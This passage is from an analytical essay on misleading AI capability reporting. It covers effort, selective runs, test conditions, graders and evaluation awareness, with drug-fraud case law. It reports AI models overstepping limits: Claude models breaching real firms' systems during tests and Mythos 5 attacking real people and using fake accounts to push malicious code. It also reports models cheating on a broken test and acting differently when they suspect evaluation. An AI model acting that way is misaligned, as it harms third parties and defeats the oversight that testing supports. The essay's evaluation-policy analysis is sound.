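No developer could comply with a rule that required reporting the best a model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation is enough. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose steadily with computing power, with no plateau. Nearly every published score therefore understates the model's ability to some degree. A developer could argue that readers know this, and that a court that punished understatement would have to punish everyone.

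A test result can understate a model's ability without misleading anyone. If a developer writes that its model solved 5 tasks with one attempt each, the sentence is accurate and fair even if a thousand attempts would have solved 20, because readers know what the testers did and can ask for more. Readers are misled when they mistake the result of a slight effort for the result of a serious one. The law should therefore require developers to describe the effort they made, which they always know, and it doesn't need to define maximum effort.

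Testers can also judge when they have done enough for a particular purpose. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points, so further gains quickly become expensive. AISI and Irregular suggest tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go to runs that will not succeed. A developer that tested beyond the point where an attacker would give up has a good answer to the charge that it should have tried harder. These methods come from cybersecurity, where testers can check success cheaply, and they may work less well in biology.

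The lack of an upper limit causes more trouble for thresholds than for scores. The threshold in the worked example is 30%, or 15 tasks. If the model has a 25% chance of solving each of 20 tasks on any one attempt, it would solve about 14 on average with four attempts per task and about 15 with five. A threshold that doesn't specify the number of attempts therefore lets the developer choose which side of it the model falls on. OpenAI's protein test avoids this by fixing the number at four. Four may be too few, but outsiders can see the number and dispute it.

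## Reporting only the favourable results

The developer in the worked example ran two tests that differed in effort and published the lower score. A developer can also mislead readers when every run uses the same effort, by running a test several times, or in several versions, and publishing the result it likes best. The published number is correct, but readers take it for a typical result.

### How selection lowers a score

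Models answer partly at random, so repeated runs of the same test give different scores. Suppose again that the model in the worked example has a 25% chance on each of 20 tasks and no chance on the other 30. It would solve 5 tasks on average, but any one run might give 3 or 7.

Suppose the developer runs the whole test n times and reports only the lowest score. The lowest score is at least k only if the model solves at least k tasks in every run, which has probability P(X ≥ k)<sup>n</sup>, where X is the number of tasks solved in one run. The expected lowest score is the sum of these probabilities for k from 1 to 20.

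| Runs | Expected lowest score | Share of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 3.4% |

Reporting only the most favourable of five runs is enough to cut the reported score almost in half. This doesn't work with a model that always solves the same 5 tasks, because every run gives a score of 5.

A drop from 10% to 5.7% doesn't change which safeguards the framework requires, so a court might call it immaterial. Selective reporting matters much more near a threshold. If the framework allows five attempts per task, the same model solves about 15.3 tasks on average, just above the threshold of 15, but a single run would still fall below 15 about a third of the time. If the developer ran the test five times, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one run fell below the threshold.

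A team can end up reporting only its favourable results without planning to. If it gets 16, it may suspect a bug and run the test again. If it then gets 15, it may change a setting and try once more. When it gets 13, it stops because nothing looks wrong any more. Each rerun has an innocent explanation, but the team only looks for bugs when it dislikes the score. With this model, a developer that stops at the first score below 15 needs about three runs on average.

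Developers can also choose which tasks or whole tests to report. In the worked example, "The model solved none of our 20 hardest tasks" would be true of the single-attempt test and would sound more reassuring than 10%. GPT-5.6 passed three of OpenAI's four tests for High capability in biology, so a card that mentioned only the fourth would have suggested that the model lacked that capability.

Developers train many versions of a model before they release one. They can test several and publish only the best score, or publish one version's score and release another.

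### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Researchers have unusually good data on how companies choose among versions on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity. Users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies test unreleased variants in private and publish only the score they wanted.

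Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10. The researchers saw none from academic laboratories, which may not have known that the site allowed private variants.

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of those variants, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so luck alone can explain the gap. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

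The identical copies are clearer evidence, because the higher-scoring of two different versions may really be the better model. If 27 identical variants each had a 95% margin of error of 20 points, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20, which is inconsistent. Many of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though they disclose this.

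Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena shows that large developers will choose which scores to publish when a site lets them. Those scores are not statements about catastrophic risk, because Chatbot Arena measures whether people like a model's answers.

Selection is harder to document in safety tests. Meta's variants answered questions on a public website, where outsiders could count them, but developers usually run dangerous-capability evaluations on their own computers. McCaslin and colleagues list selective testing and disclosure among the known faults of AI model reports, and give the example of developers that publish only results obtained with safeguards on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, but treats this as a general risk and names no developer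 that has done so. Neither paper describes a developer that reran a biology test until the score fell. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because discarded runs don't appear in system cards.

Drug companies have been selecting results for much longer, and two American cases show how the law responds.

### The Harkonen prosecution

W. Scott Harkonen was the chief executive of InterMune, which earned most of its revenue from the drug Actimmune. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Actimmune for two rare childhood diseases. InterMune wanted to sell it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, at about $50,000 per patient per year. The fullest account is the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013), which gives the prosecution's view.

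InterMune ran a large trial in which neither patients nor researchers knew who was getting the drug. Before seeing any results, the researchers fixed a protocol that made survival without worsening lung function the primary endpoint, the main outcome by which they would judge the drug. They also ranked ten secondary endpoints and listed eight exploratory ones. Survival alone ranked seventh among the secondary endpoints, partly because they feared that too few patients would die for a reliable comparison.

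The trial missed its primary endpoint and all ten secondary ones. InterMune's chief statistician then looked at survival among patients with better lung function, an analysis that was not in the protocol. Harkonen asked for more analyses, so the statistician split the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, then combined the mild and moderate cases on Harkonen's instructions. In that combined group, 6 of 126 patients on the drug died (4.8%), compared with 21 of 128 on the placebo (16.4%). Among the severe cases, the death rate was higher on the drug than on the placebo.

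A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the drug does nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values improved as the analysis went on:

| Analysis | In the protocol? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without worsening lung function | Yes, primary | 0.52 |
| Survival, all patients | Yes, seventh secondary | 0.084 |
| Survival, patients with better lung function | No | 0.024 |
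| Survival, mild and moderate cases | No | 0.004 |

In August 2002 Harkonen issued a press release headed "InterMune Announces Phase III Data Demonstrating Survival Benefit of Actimmune in IPF". In a second line, he claimed a 70% cut in deaths among patients with mild to moderate disease. He disclosed that the primary endpoint had failed to reach statistical significance, but left out that all ten secondary endpoints had failed and that InterMune had chosen the mild to moderate subgroup after seeing the data.

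Thomas Fleming, a statistician who chaired the trial's outside monitoring committee, explained at Harkonen's trial why this mattered. To judge a marksman who has hit the target, you need to know how many shots he took. If a useless drug had 19 independent endpoints, the chance that at least one would fall below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95<sup>19</sup>, or about 62%. (Real endpoints overlap, so the true chance is lower.)

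A crude correction multiplies the p-value by the number of analyses. Correcting for only the three rounds of unplanned analysis raises it from 0.004 to 0.012, which is still statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but including the 19 planned endpoints raises it to 0.088, which isn't. Statisticians can argue about which correction is fairer, but readers of the press release couldn't make either because they didn't know how many analyses InterMune had run.

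A jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud and acquitted him of misbranding the drug. Prosecutors had strong evidence about what he knew. Witnesses testified that he planned to have the statistician "cut that data and slice it" until they got the results they wanted. He kept some of the analyses from the FDA so that InterMune wouldn't appear to be hunting for a better result, and he stopped the company's clinical and statistical staff from reviewing the full draft. The government asked for ten years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $20,000 fine.

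The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013), an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts. Harkonen argued that he had taken part in a genuine scientific debate. The judges agreed that genuine debates are not fraud, but held that the jury had found a deliberate attempt to mislead. They wrote that his methods "were not on trial", only the way he had presented the analyses. They also held that a statement can be fraudulent without being literally false. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2013.

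In 2003, InterMune began a new trial of the drug in patients with mild and moderate cases, and stopped it in 2007 because the drug did not help them, according to a court order posted on the FDA Law Blog.

President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021. The White House (2021) said the conviction was based on "a misleading caption in a press release". Mealey's (2023), in *Presidential Pardon Doesn’t Erase Drug Exec Harkonen’s Wire Fraud Conviction*, reported that a Delaware judge still refused to make his former company and its insurer pay for his defence.

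### The scientists' objection

Many scientists thought the prosecution was dangerous. The Stanford biostatistician Steven Goodman told *The Washington Post* that if courts applied the same rule to scientists, "a sizable proportion of them might be in jail today" (quoted in Grens, *Criminal Hype*). PhRMA (2013), the drug industry's trade association, argued in a brief that the Constitution protects any interpretation of data that reasonable scientists could debate.

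The lawyer Nathan Schachtman, who co-wrote a brief supporting Harkonen, argued on his blog, Schachtman Law (2015), that unplanned subgroup analyses are common in science. In a survey of trials in a leading medical journal, it was unclear for 68% of the trials whether researchers had planned their subgroup analyses in advance. The US National Institutes of Health once announced benefits of an eye supplement in two subgroups without mentioning that researchers had chosen them afterwards. Schachtman also accused the government of hypocrisy, because it had argued in *Matrixx* that evidence can matter without statistical significance.

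Harkonen's trial lawyers called no statistician to make these points. Goodman and another eminent statistician, Donald Rubin, supported him in written declarations only after the verdict, and the appeals court refused to consider evidence that the jury had not heard. The courts therefore never properly tested the scientific side of the dispute.

The objection is strongest against punishing the word "demonstrating" and much weaker against punishing the omission. Scientists disagree about how much evidence "demonstrating" requires, and prison is a harsh way to settle that disagreement. But Harkonen could have argued for the survival benefit as strongly as he liked if he had told readers how he found it. A former InterMune statistician testified that unplanned analyses are good science when researchers use them to suggest the next study, but that he "winced" at the release because it overstated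 how conclusive the results were. Many people leave out the same information, but that does not show that readers account for the omission.

Patti Zettler argued in Stanford Law School's *U.S. v. Harkonen* (2013) that working scientists had little to fear, because Harkonen was a chief executive with a financial motive, telling investors about his company's prospects. This is less reassuring for people who write system cards. They are often researchers reporting their own experiments, but they also work for a company that wants to sell the model, and many own its shares. However, SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize companies with fines, so applying those laws to selective reporting would not send a scientist to prison over a disputed inference.

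### The patients Cassava left out

In September 2024 Cassava Sciences agreed to pay $40 million to settle charges over its trial of an Alzheimer's drug. The SEC (2024) alleged that the company had reported memory results from a subset of patients that an executive, Lindsay Burns, had picked by hand.

The trial had 64 patients. According to the law firm Cooley's blog, Cooley PubCo (2024), the SEC believed that Burns removed patients while she could see which of them had taken the drug. She first removed those with missing data and those who had not taken the drug. She then removed the highest and lowest performers, based on their scores at the start of the trial, until the treated patients appeared to do better than those on the placebo. In all, she removed 40% of the patients. Fierce Biotech's *Cassava, former execs ink SEC deal to resolve allegations* reports that the protocol contained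 no such rule.

The exclusions reversed the result. Across all patients, the average number of errors on a memory test fell by 3.4 on the placebo, by 2.8 on the low dose and not at all on the high dose. In the results Cassava presented, errors fell by 1.5 on the placebo and by up to 5.7 on the drug. Cassava also reported a favourable measure of spatial memory Burns had picked after seeing the data, and left out the measures it had earlier called key. It later raised $260 million.

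Cassava told investors in a presentation that it had calculated the effects "after removing the most and least impaired subjects". The SEC still considered the results misleading, because investors could not tell that Cassava had excluded 40% of the patients or that the benefit disappeared when those patients were included.

The SEC accused the company and its executives of negligence, so it did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. They settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and no court has ruled on whether the SEC's account was right.

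### Telling a summary from a deception

Some of Burns's exclusions were sensible. A patient who never took a drug reveals little about whether it works, just as a task with a broken answer key reveals little about a model. Researchers can check an exclusion by asking whether they would still have made it if it had made the result worse. By the SEC's account, Burns's later exclusions fail this check because she kept removing patients until she saw the difference she wanted.

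Choosing a result after seeing it isn't deceptive if readers know it was chosen that way. In both cases, the company gave readers a false idea of how the result came about. Harkonen's readers thought they were seeing the outcome of a controlled trial, and Cassava's thought they were seeing data from most of the patients. Both companies disclosed a little, but not the facts that would have made a reader discount the claim.

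Suppose the developer in the worked example runs the single-attempt test five times, and the lowest score is 3 of 50 tasks. If the developer writes "the model solved 3 of 50 tasks", a reader will assume that 3 is typical. "In the lowest of five runs, the model solved 3 of 50 tasks" is honest, though a reader will want the other four scores. If the developer writes "across repeated runs, scores stayed below our threshold" and one run crossed it, the statement is false.

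### Where AI tests differ from drug trials

Prosecutors could compare Harkonen's press release with a protocol InterMune wrote before it saw the data. AI developers rarely register their tests in advance, so there is usually no primary endpoint to check the reported results against. A developer can claim afterwards that the single-attempt score was always its main measure, and a regulator would need emails or test logs to show otherwise. The frontier AI framework is a partial substitute if it names the tests and thresholds, but many frameworks describe thresholds in words rather than numbers and don't specify the tests.

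Developers can also rerun AI tests quickly and cheaply. InterMune could reanalyse its data, but it could not quickly repeat the trial. An AI team might run a test dozens of times in a week, mostly to fix its own software. This gives the team more results to choose from, and also more occasions to discard a result for an honest reason. Outsiders with the right access can repeat the test too, which is rarely practical with a drug trial.

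The biggest difference is that a drug company wants to find an effect, while an AI developer testing for danger usually hopes to find nothing. Drug trials guard against false discoveries, so a sloppy trial usually hurts the company that runs it, but a sloppy danger test helps the developer because bugs and weak prompts tend to lower the score. This is another reason not to dismiss a high score merely because it isn't statistically significant.

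Readers should be suspicious when a developer looks through its data and finds a reassuring subset it hadn't planned to analyse, as they should have been with Actimmune. They have less reason to suspect an alarming subset, because the developer had no motive to search for one. An alarming result could still be a fluke. In the worked example, the highest of five runs would average about 7.3 tasks, or 15%, for a model whose true average is 10%. The developer can say that the result may be a fluke and run the test again, as long as it reports both runs.

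### Three remedies

Advance registration would give AI tests the protocol they lack, because the developer would record the tasks, the number of attempts and runs, the scoring rule and the threshold before testing. A 2015 study by Kaplan and Irvin, cited by Schachtman Law, found that large medical trials funded by the US government have reported more null results over time. Schachtman suggests that wider publication of protocols may be one cause, along with a greater willingness to publish disappointing results.

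Registration makes deception easier to prove but doesn't prevent it, since both InterMune and Cassava had protocols. Cheating is also easier with AI tests than with drug trials, because a developer could run the test privately before registering the plan. To prevent this, the developer could register before it finishes training the model, or an outside evaluator could withhold the tasks until test day. The plan could go to a regulator in confidence if publishing the tasks would be dangerous or would let developers train their models on them. Testers should still be able to try new methods as they learn, provided they label those results as unplanned.

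A large developer could put the plan in its frontier AI framework. Departing from the plan might then violate SB 53's separate duty to follow the framework, and the good-faith exception does not apply to that duty. However, this gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Listing every run is a more direct remedy. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. A leaderboard's operator can enforce these rules because it runs the tests. A developer that runs its own tests can leave some runs off the list, so someone independent would have to check its logs. A full list may also overwhelm readers with failed and trivial runs. Listing weak runs in full doesn't make them strong evidence, and *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present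 complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation when it shows only that they filled in the form.

The simplest remedy is to state the selection rule in a sentence, such as "we report the average of all completed runs" or "we excluded two tasks whose answer keys were wrong". If the stated rule is false, it is a misstatement of fact that anyone with the test logs can expose. But a true statement of the rule can still leave out important information. For example, "we report the final run" sounds neutral, but it would also be true if a team had rerun the test until the score fell below the threshold.

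For most tests, it should be enough to report the selection rule, the number of runs and the range of scores. "We ran the test five times and the model solved between 3 and 7 tasks, with an average of 5" is hardly longer than the misleading version. Registration is worth the extra trouble for the few tests that determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards, because a single favourable run on one of them can change what the developer has to do.

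## Leaving out the test conditions

A developer can make a serious effort, publish every run and still mislead readers about what a score describes. The 10% in the worked example means less if the developer tested an early version of the model, or if safeguards made the model refuse half the tasks. Such conditions usually take only a few words to state. If the developer leaves them out, readers tend to assume that it tested the model it released and that the test worked as planned.

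### The version and its safeguards

Evaluators often have to test a model before it is finished. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9, 2026, with the biological content filter switched off, and its report discloses all of this. Without these details, a reader would assume the scores were for the released model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that earlier versions are often less capable, so this mistake will usually make the released model look safer than it is. Developers can avoid the problem by testing the final version, as Anthropic did in its last round of biosecurity tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

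A model tested with its safeguards on may score low only because it refused to answer. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from its model Llama 3.1. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that this sentence doesn't show whether Meta tested the model with or without safeguards. A reader might infer that Llama 3.1 lacked dangerous knowledge, but that wouldn't follow if Meta had tested only a model that refuses. The difference matters because anyone can download Llama and train the refusals away.

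Labels don't always show whether a model still refused requests during testing. In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", but they still refused requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its older Claude models for weapons tests without saying how often that version refused.

Bowen and colleagues propose that developers report results both before and after they add safeguards. To show why, they compared four models on chemistry. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough for the models to answer. Then they had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

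| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 had much more knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a jailbreak or a theft of its weights would have been more serious. Someone who saw only the refusals would think the two models were equally safe. The figures are rough (10–15% of 39 requests is four to six), but the comparison doesn't depend on their precision.

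One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety. If a model can't help with a weapon even without safeguards, it hardly matters how often it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates show whether the safeguards will be good enough for the next, more capable model. That is a good reason to require both results, but it doesn't make every card with one result misleading. A developer can leave out the refusal rate if it bases "the model lacks this ability" on tests without safeguards, but the same statement is a half-truth if it is based on refusals.

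Turning safeguards off does not always raise a model's score. McCaslin and colleagues note that the version of o1 with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's system card, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages other abilities.

### Tools, network access and broken tests

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice then, and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Without these details, a reader might mistakenly infer from the 9 of 43 figure that the model had broken out of a sealed environment,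 or that one in five cybersecurity tasks would go the same way for an ordinary customer.

Sometimes the test environment makes success impossible. AISI once misconfigured a cyber capability test so that no model could solve it, and noticed how hard the model was trying to cheat. If 10 of the 50 tasks in the worked example had been broken in this way, a model that solved 5 would have solved 12.5% of the working tasks, a small correction from 10%. If 40 had been broken, the same 5 successes would be 50% of the working tasks.

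### Questions, graders and experts

A model may have seen the test questions during training. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally got into the training data, and left BIG-bench out of its results. If it had reported the score without comment, readers would have mistaken memorized answers for skill. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. SecureBio forbids companies to train on its evaluations, and it reports only summary scores so that they can't tune a model to particular tasks.

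Leaked questions usually raise a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, which makes the model look more dangerous. A developer therefore gains nothing by hiding the leak and might instead exaggerate it to explain away an alarming result. On an alignment evaluation, a developer has an incentive to hide the leak, because a model trained on the questions will look better behaved than it is.

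The answer format can also affect how models compare. In its report on o3, OpenAI gave the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on an early version of SecureBio's virology exam that had one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, use this case to show how a reader could wrongly infer that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI was hardly at fault, since it had stated the format and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended one. But few readers would have guessed that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

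Long answers need a grader, which is often another AI model. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which such graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably. Good evaluators measure their graders' errors. When AISI used an automatic monitor to count attempts at cheating, it compared the monitor's findings with examples people had identified by hand, and described its counts as lower bounds. Without that warning, readers would assume the monitor had detected every attempt.

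Small grading errors add up when a test allows retries. Suppose an automatic grader accepts 2% of wrong answers. If a model fails a task ten times, the chance that the grader accepts at least one of the failures is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. A model that solved 12 of the 50 tasks (24%) would also get credit for about 7 of the other 38, and the developer would record 19 (38%). With this grader, the true score in the worked example would be about 24%, which is below the threshold.

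Graders can also reject correct answers. If a grader did this on a quarter of the tasks because the answers used unexpected units, a model that solved 19 tasks would get credit for about 14. A developer may therefore be right to distrust its 38% score because of the grader, but it should publish the score along with the grader's error rate.

Finally, readers need something to compare a score with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological results only with those of earlier Gemini models, which suggested modest progress. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that this comparison has its own flaw, because the experts took a harder version of the virology exam than the model did.

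### STREAM and its rivals

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM as a checklist for catching these omissions, with comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups. The table applies them to the worked example.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer would have to report |
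|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which attackers the 50 tasks represent, what score would be worrying, and a sample task |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The form of the answers, who wrote the answer key, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version, the active safeguards, and the use of one attempt without tools |
| Performance | 3 | The 10%, its margin of error, the number of runs, and any results with other tools or safeguards |
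| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results, and any serious disagreement |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives (for human or automatic graders, for example). A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it gives only the required minimum, and otherwise nothing. For the model version, the minimum is to state which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether it had its full safeguards. If the developer tested only other versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how their abilities differ from the released model's.

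All of this must appear in the model report, so that readers don't have to search other papers for it. A developer can withhold sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report. The points measure only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a bad test or a dangerous model.

Reed and two colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because the companies were among the most open. Even so, the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partly. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and one of the tests in the o3 report met 11 of 20. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the developers gave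 a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion.

Those reports are now old, and three is a small sample. Some gaps have narrowed since, as OpenAI's numerical thresholds for GPT-5.6 show.

Following STREAM would have improved the system card in the worked example, but perhaps not enough. The developer would have had to state that the 10% came from one attempt without tools. It might not have had to publish the 38%, because STREAM's criterion on alternative test conditions mainly covers changes such as different safeguards or tools, and usually not more attempts at the same tasks. None of the 28 criteria covers leaked questions or evaluation awareness.

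*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta, 2025) fills the first of those gaps with a 27-item questionnaire about who made a test, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. The reliability section includes the risk that test questions have leaked into training data. The factsheet describes a test in general, for any kind of AI system, while STREAM describes what happened when a developer gave a test to a particular model. A benchmark's maker could fill in the factsheet perfectly years before a developer ran the test on the wrong version of a model, so the factsheet would not reveal that error. Readers of a system card therefore need STREAM's information more, and the factsheet is most useful for a private test that has no published description.

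The proposal by Bowen and colleagues is narrower than either because it covers only one condition, but it goes further on it. STREAM lets a developer test only with safeguards on, provided it says so and explains why it didn't try to get around them. Bowen and colleagues would require it to test without safeguards as well and disclose the results to a government body, even if it published only whether the model had crossed a threshold.

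No law has adopted these checklists, and leaving an item blank doesn't by itself make a card misleading. While preparing its framework, *Evaluation Cards* asked 12 practitioners which items were essential to their work and which only enriched it. A court could use the same distinction. In the worked example, learning that the model refused half the questions would change a reader's mind, but learning the affiliation of the people who wrote the answer key rarely would.

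### A model that suspects a test

Bowen and colleagues say that their proposal deals mainly with misuse by people, not with models that might deceive their testers. For such models, evaluation awareness may be the most important condition to report, and recent figures are high:

- Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, put awareness at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models with more reinforcement learning (training by reward).
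- In tests by AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.
- In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

These figures don't form a single trend, because considering that something might be a test is weaker than correctly identifying one. The choice of measure can even reverse a comparison between models. Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness of being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor. A developer that published only those two figures would suggest that its new model noticed tests less often, when it noticed them more often but disclosed it less often.

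A model's awareness that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Hobbhahn, who works at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 alignment tests and sees no misbehaviour. At face value, that puts the true rate of misbehaviour below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model considered in 960 of the runs that it might be in a test, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this. Forty clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 7%. Even that limit may be too low, since the model may have suspected a test in some of the 40 runs without saying so.

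Whether leaving out the 96% figure makes the score a half-truth depends on how the developer uses the score. "The model misbehaved in none of our 1,000 tests" is accurate, and in a table of results it may be fair. "Our tests show that the model behaves safely" is a claim about ordinary use. A reader would expect that opinion to fit the information the developer has, including evidence that the model usually suspected a test. A developer that knew the 96% figure and made the second statement without it would be telling a half-truth.

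The developer could reply that everyone knows models recognise tests, but that doesn't tell readers whether the figure for this model is 20% or 96%. A better reply is that the model may suspect it is being tested just as often during real work. If the rate is also 96% when it is helping customers, its behaviour in tests could be a good guide to its behaviour in use. A developer that relies on this argument would need to measure the rate in real use, and should publish both rates.

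A developer that has never measured awareness has no figure to hide, but it should say that it hasn't measured it. Outsiders can't easily do the measurement themselves. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to counter awareness that the model doesn't express.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a stronger reason to doubt a good result than to excuse a bad one. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting weren't real, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment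 even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer could therefore also mislead readers by dismissing a bad score on the grounds that "the model knew it was a test".

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the replayed scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was the reason. A developer may publish its own view, but "training has fixed the problem" would mislead if the card left out that the newer models were also more suspicious that they were being tested.

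### Conditions the developer gets wrong

All of the omissions so far involve a developer that knows its own test conditions. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that it hadn't known one of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Moyo (2026), in *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, identifies it as the security company Irregular.

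The earliest incident happened in January 2026. Anthropic began looking only after July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. On July 30, after reviewing about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The review had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic came across this set in August while preparing material for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious.

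Suppose a developer in this position had published a system card in May stating that "the model had no internet access". The sentence would have been false, although everyone who wrote and approved it believed it. Readers might have credited the model with solving a task unaided when it could have looked for help online. They might also have taken a successful attack on a real company as a sign of skill in a harmless exercise.

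The mistake would not have been a lie, so a law against knowingly false statements wouldn't cover it. California's good-faith exception would depend on whether it was reasonable to trust the partner's set-up without checking the connection. Skipping that check became harder to defend after July 21, because OpenAI's disclosure gave every developer a reason to do it.

Anthropic's wording on July 30 shows how to limit the damage from an honest mistake. It wrote that it had found three incidents, which remained true after a fourth was discovered, whereas "there were three incidents" would have been false. It also said that the post reflected its current understanding and that it would update any details that changed. Readers may still have assumed that the search covered every relevant transcript, so a developer should say how much it searched as well as what it found.

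The same approach works for a test condition. A developer can replace the bare assertion "The model had no internet access" with "Our partner configured the test without internet access, and we did not check the connection," which reports what the developer actually knows. Few companies would want to publish that they did not check, so some would probably check first.

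## Claiming that a model cannot do something

The developer in the worked example can prove that its model solved 5 of 50 tasks by producing the test records. The statement that the model "cannot meaningfully assist" with biological weapons is an inability claim, which no record can prove in the same way because it depends on an argument about why the model failed the other 45 tasks.

### The inability argument

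*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of this argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. The idea comes from older British industries. The paper illustrates the options by imagining that someone must show that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be in jail, too honest to steal, or an infant who can't walk. An inability argument treats the AI model like the infant. It is attractive because it still works if every safeguard fails.

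For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

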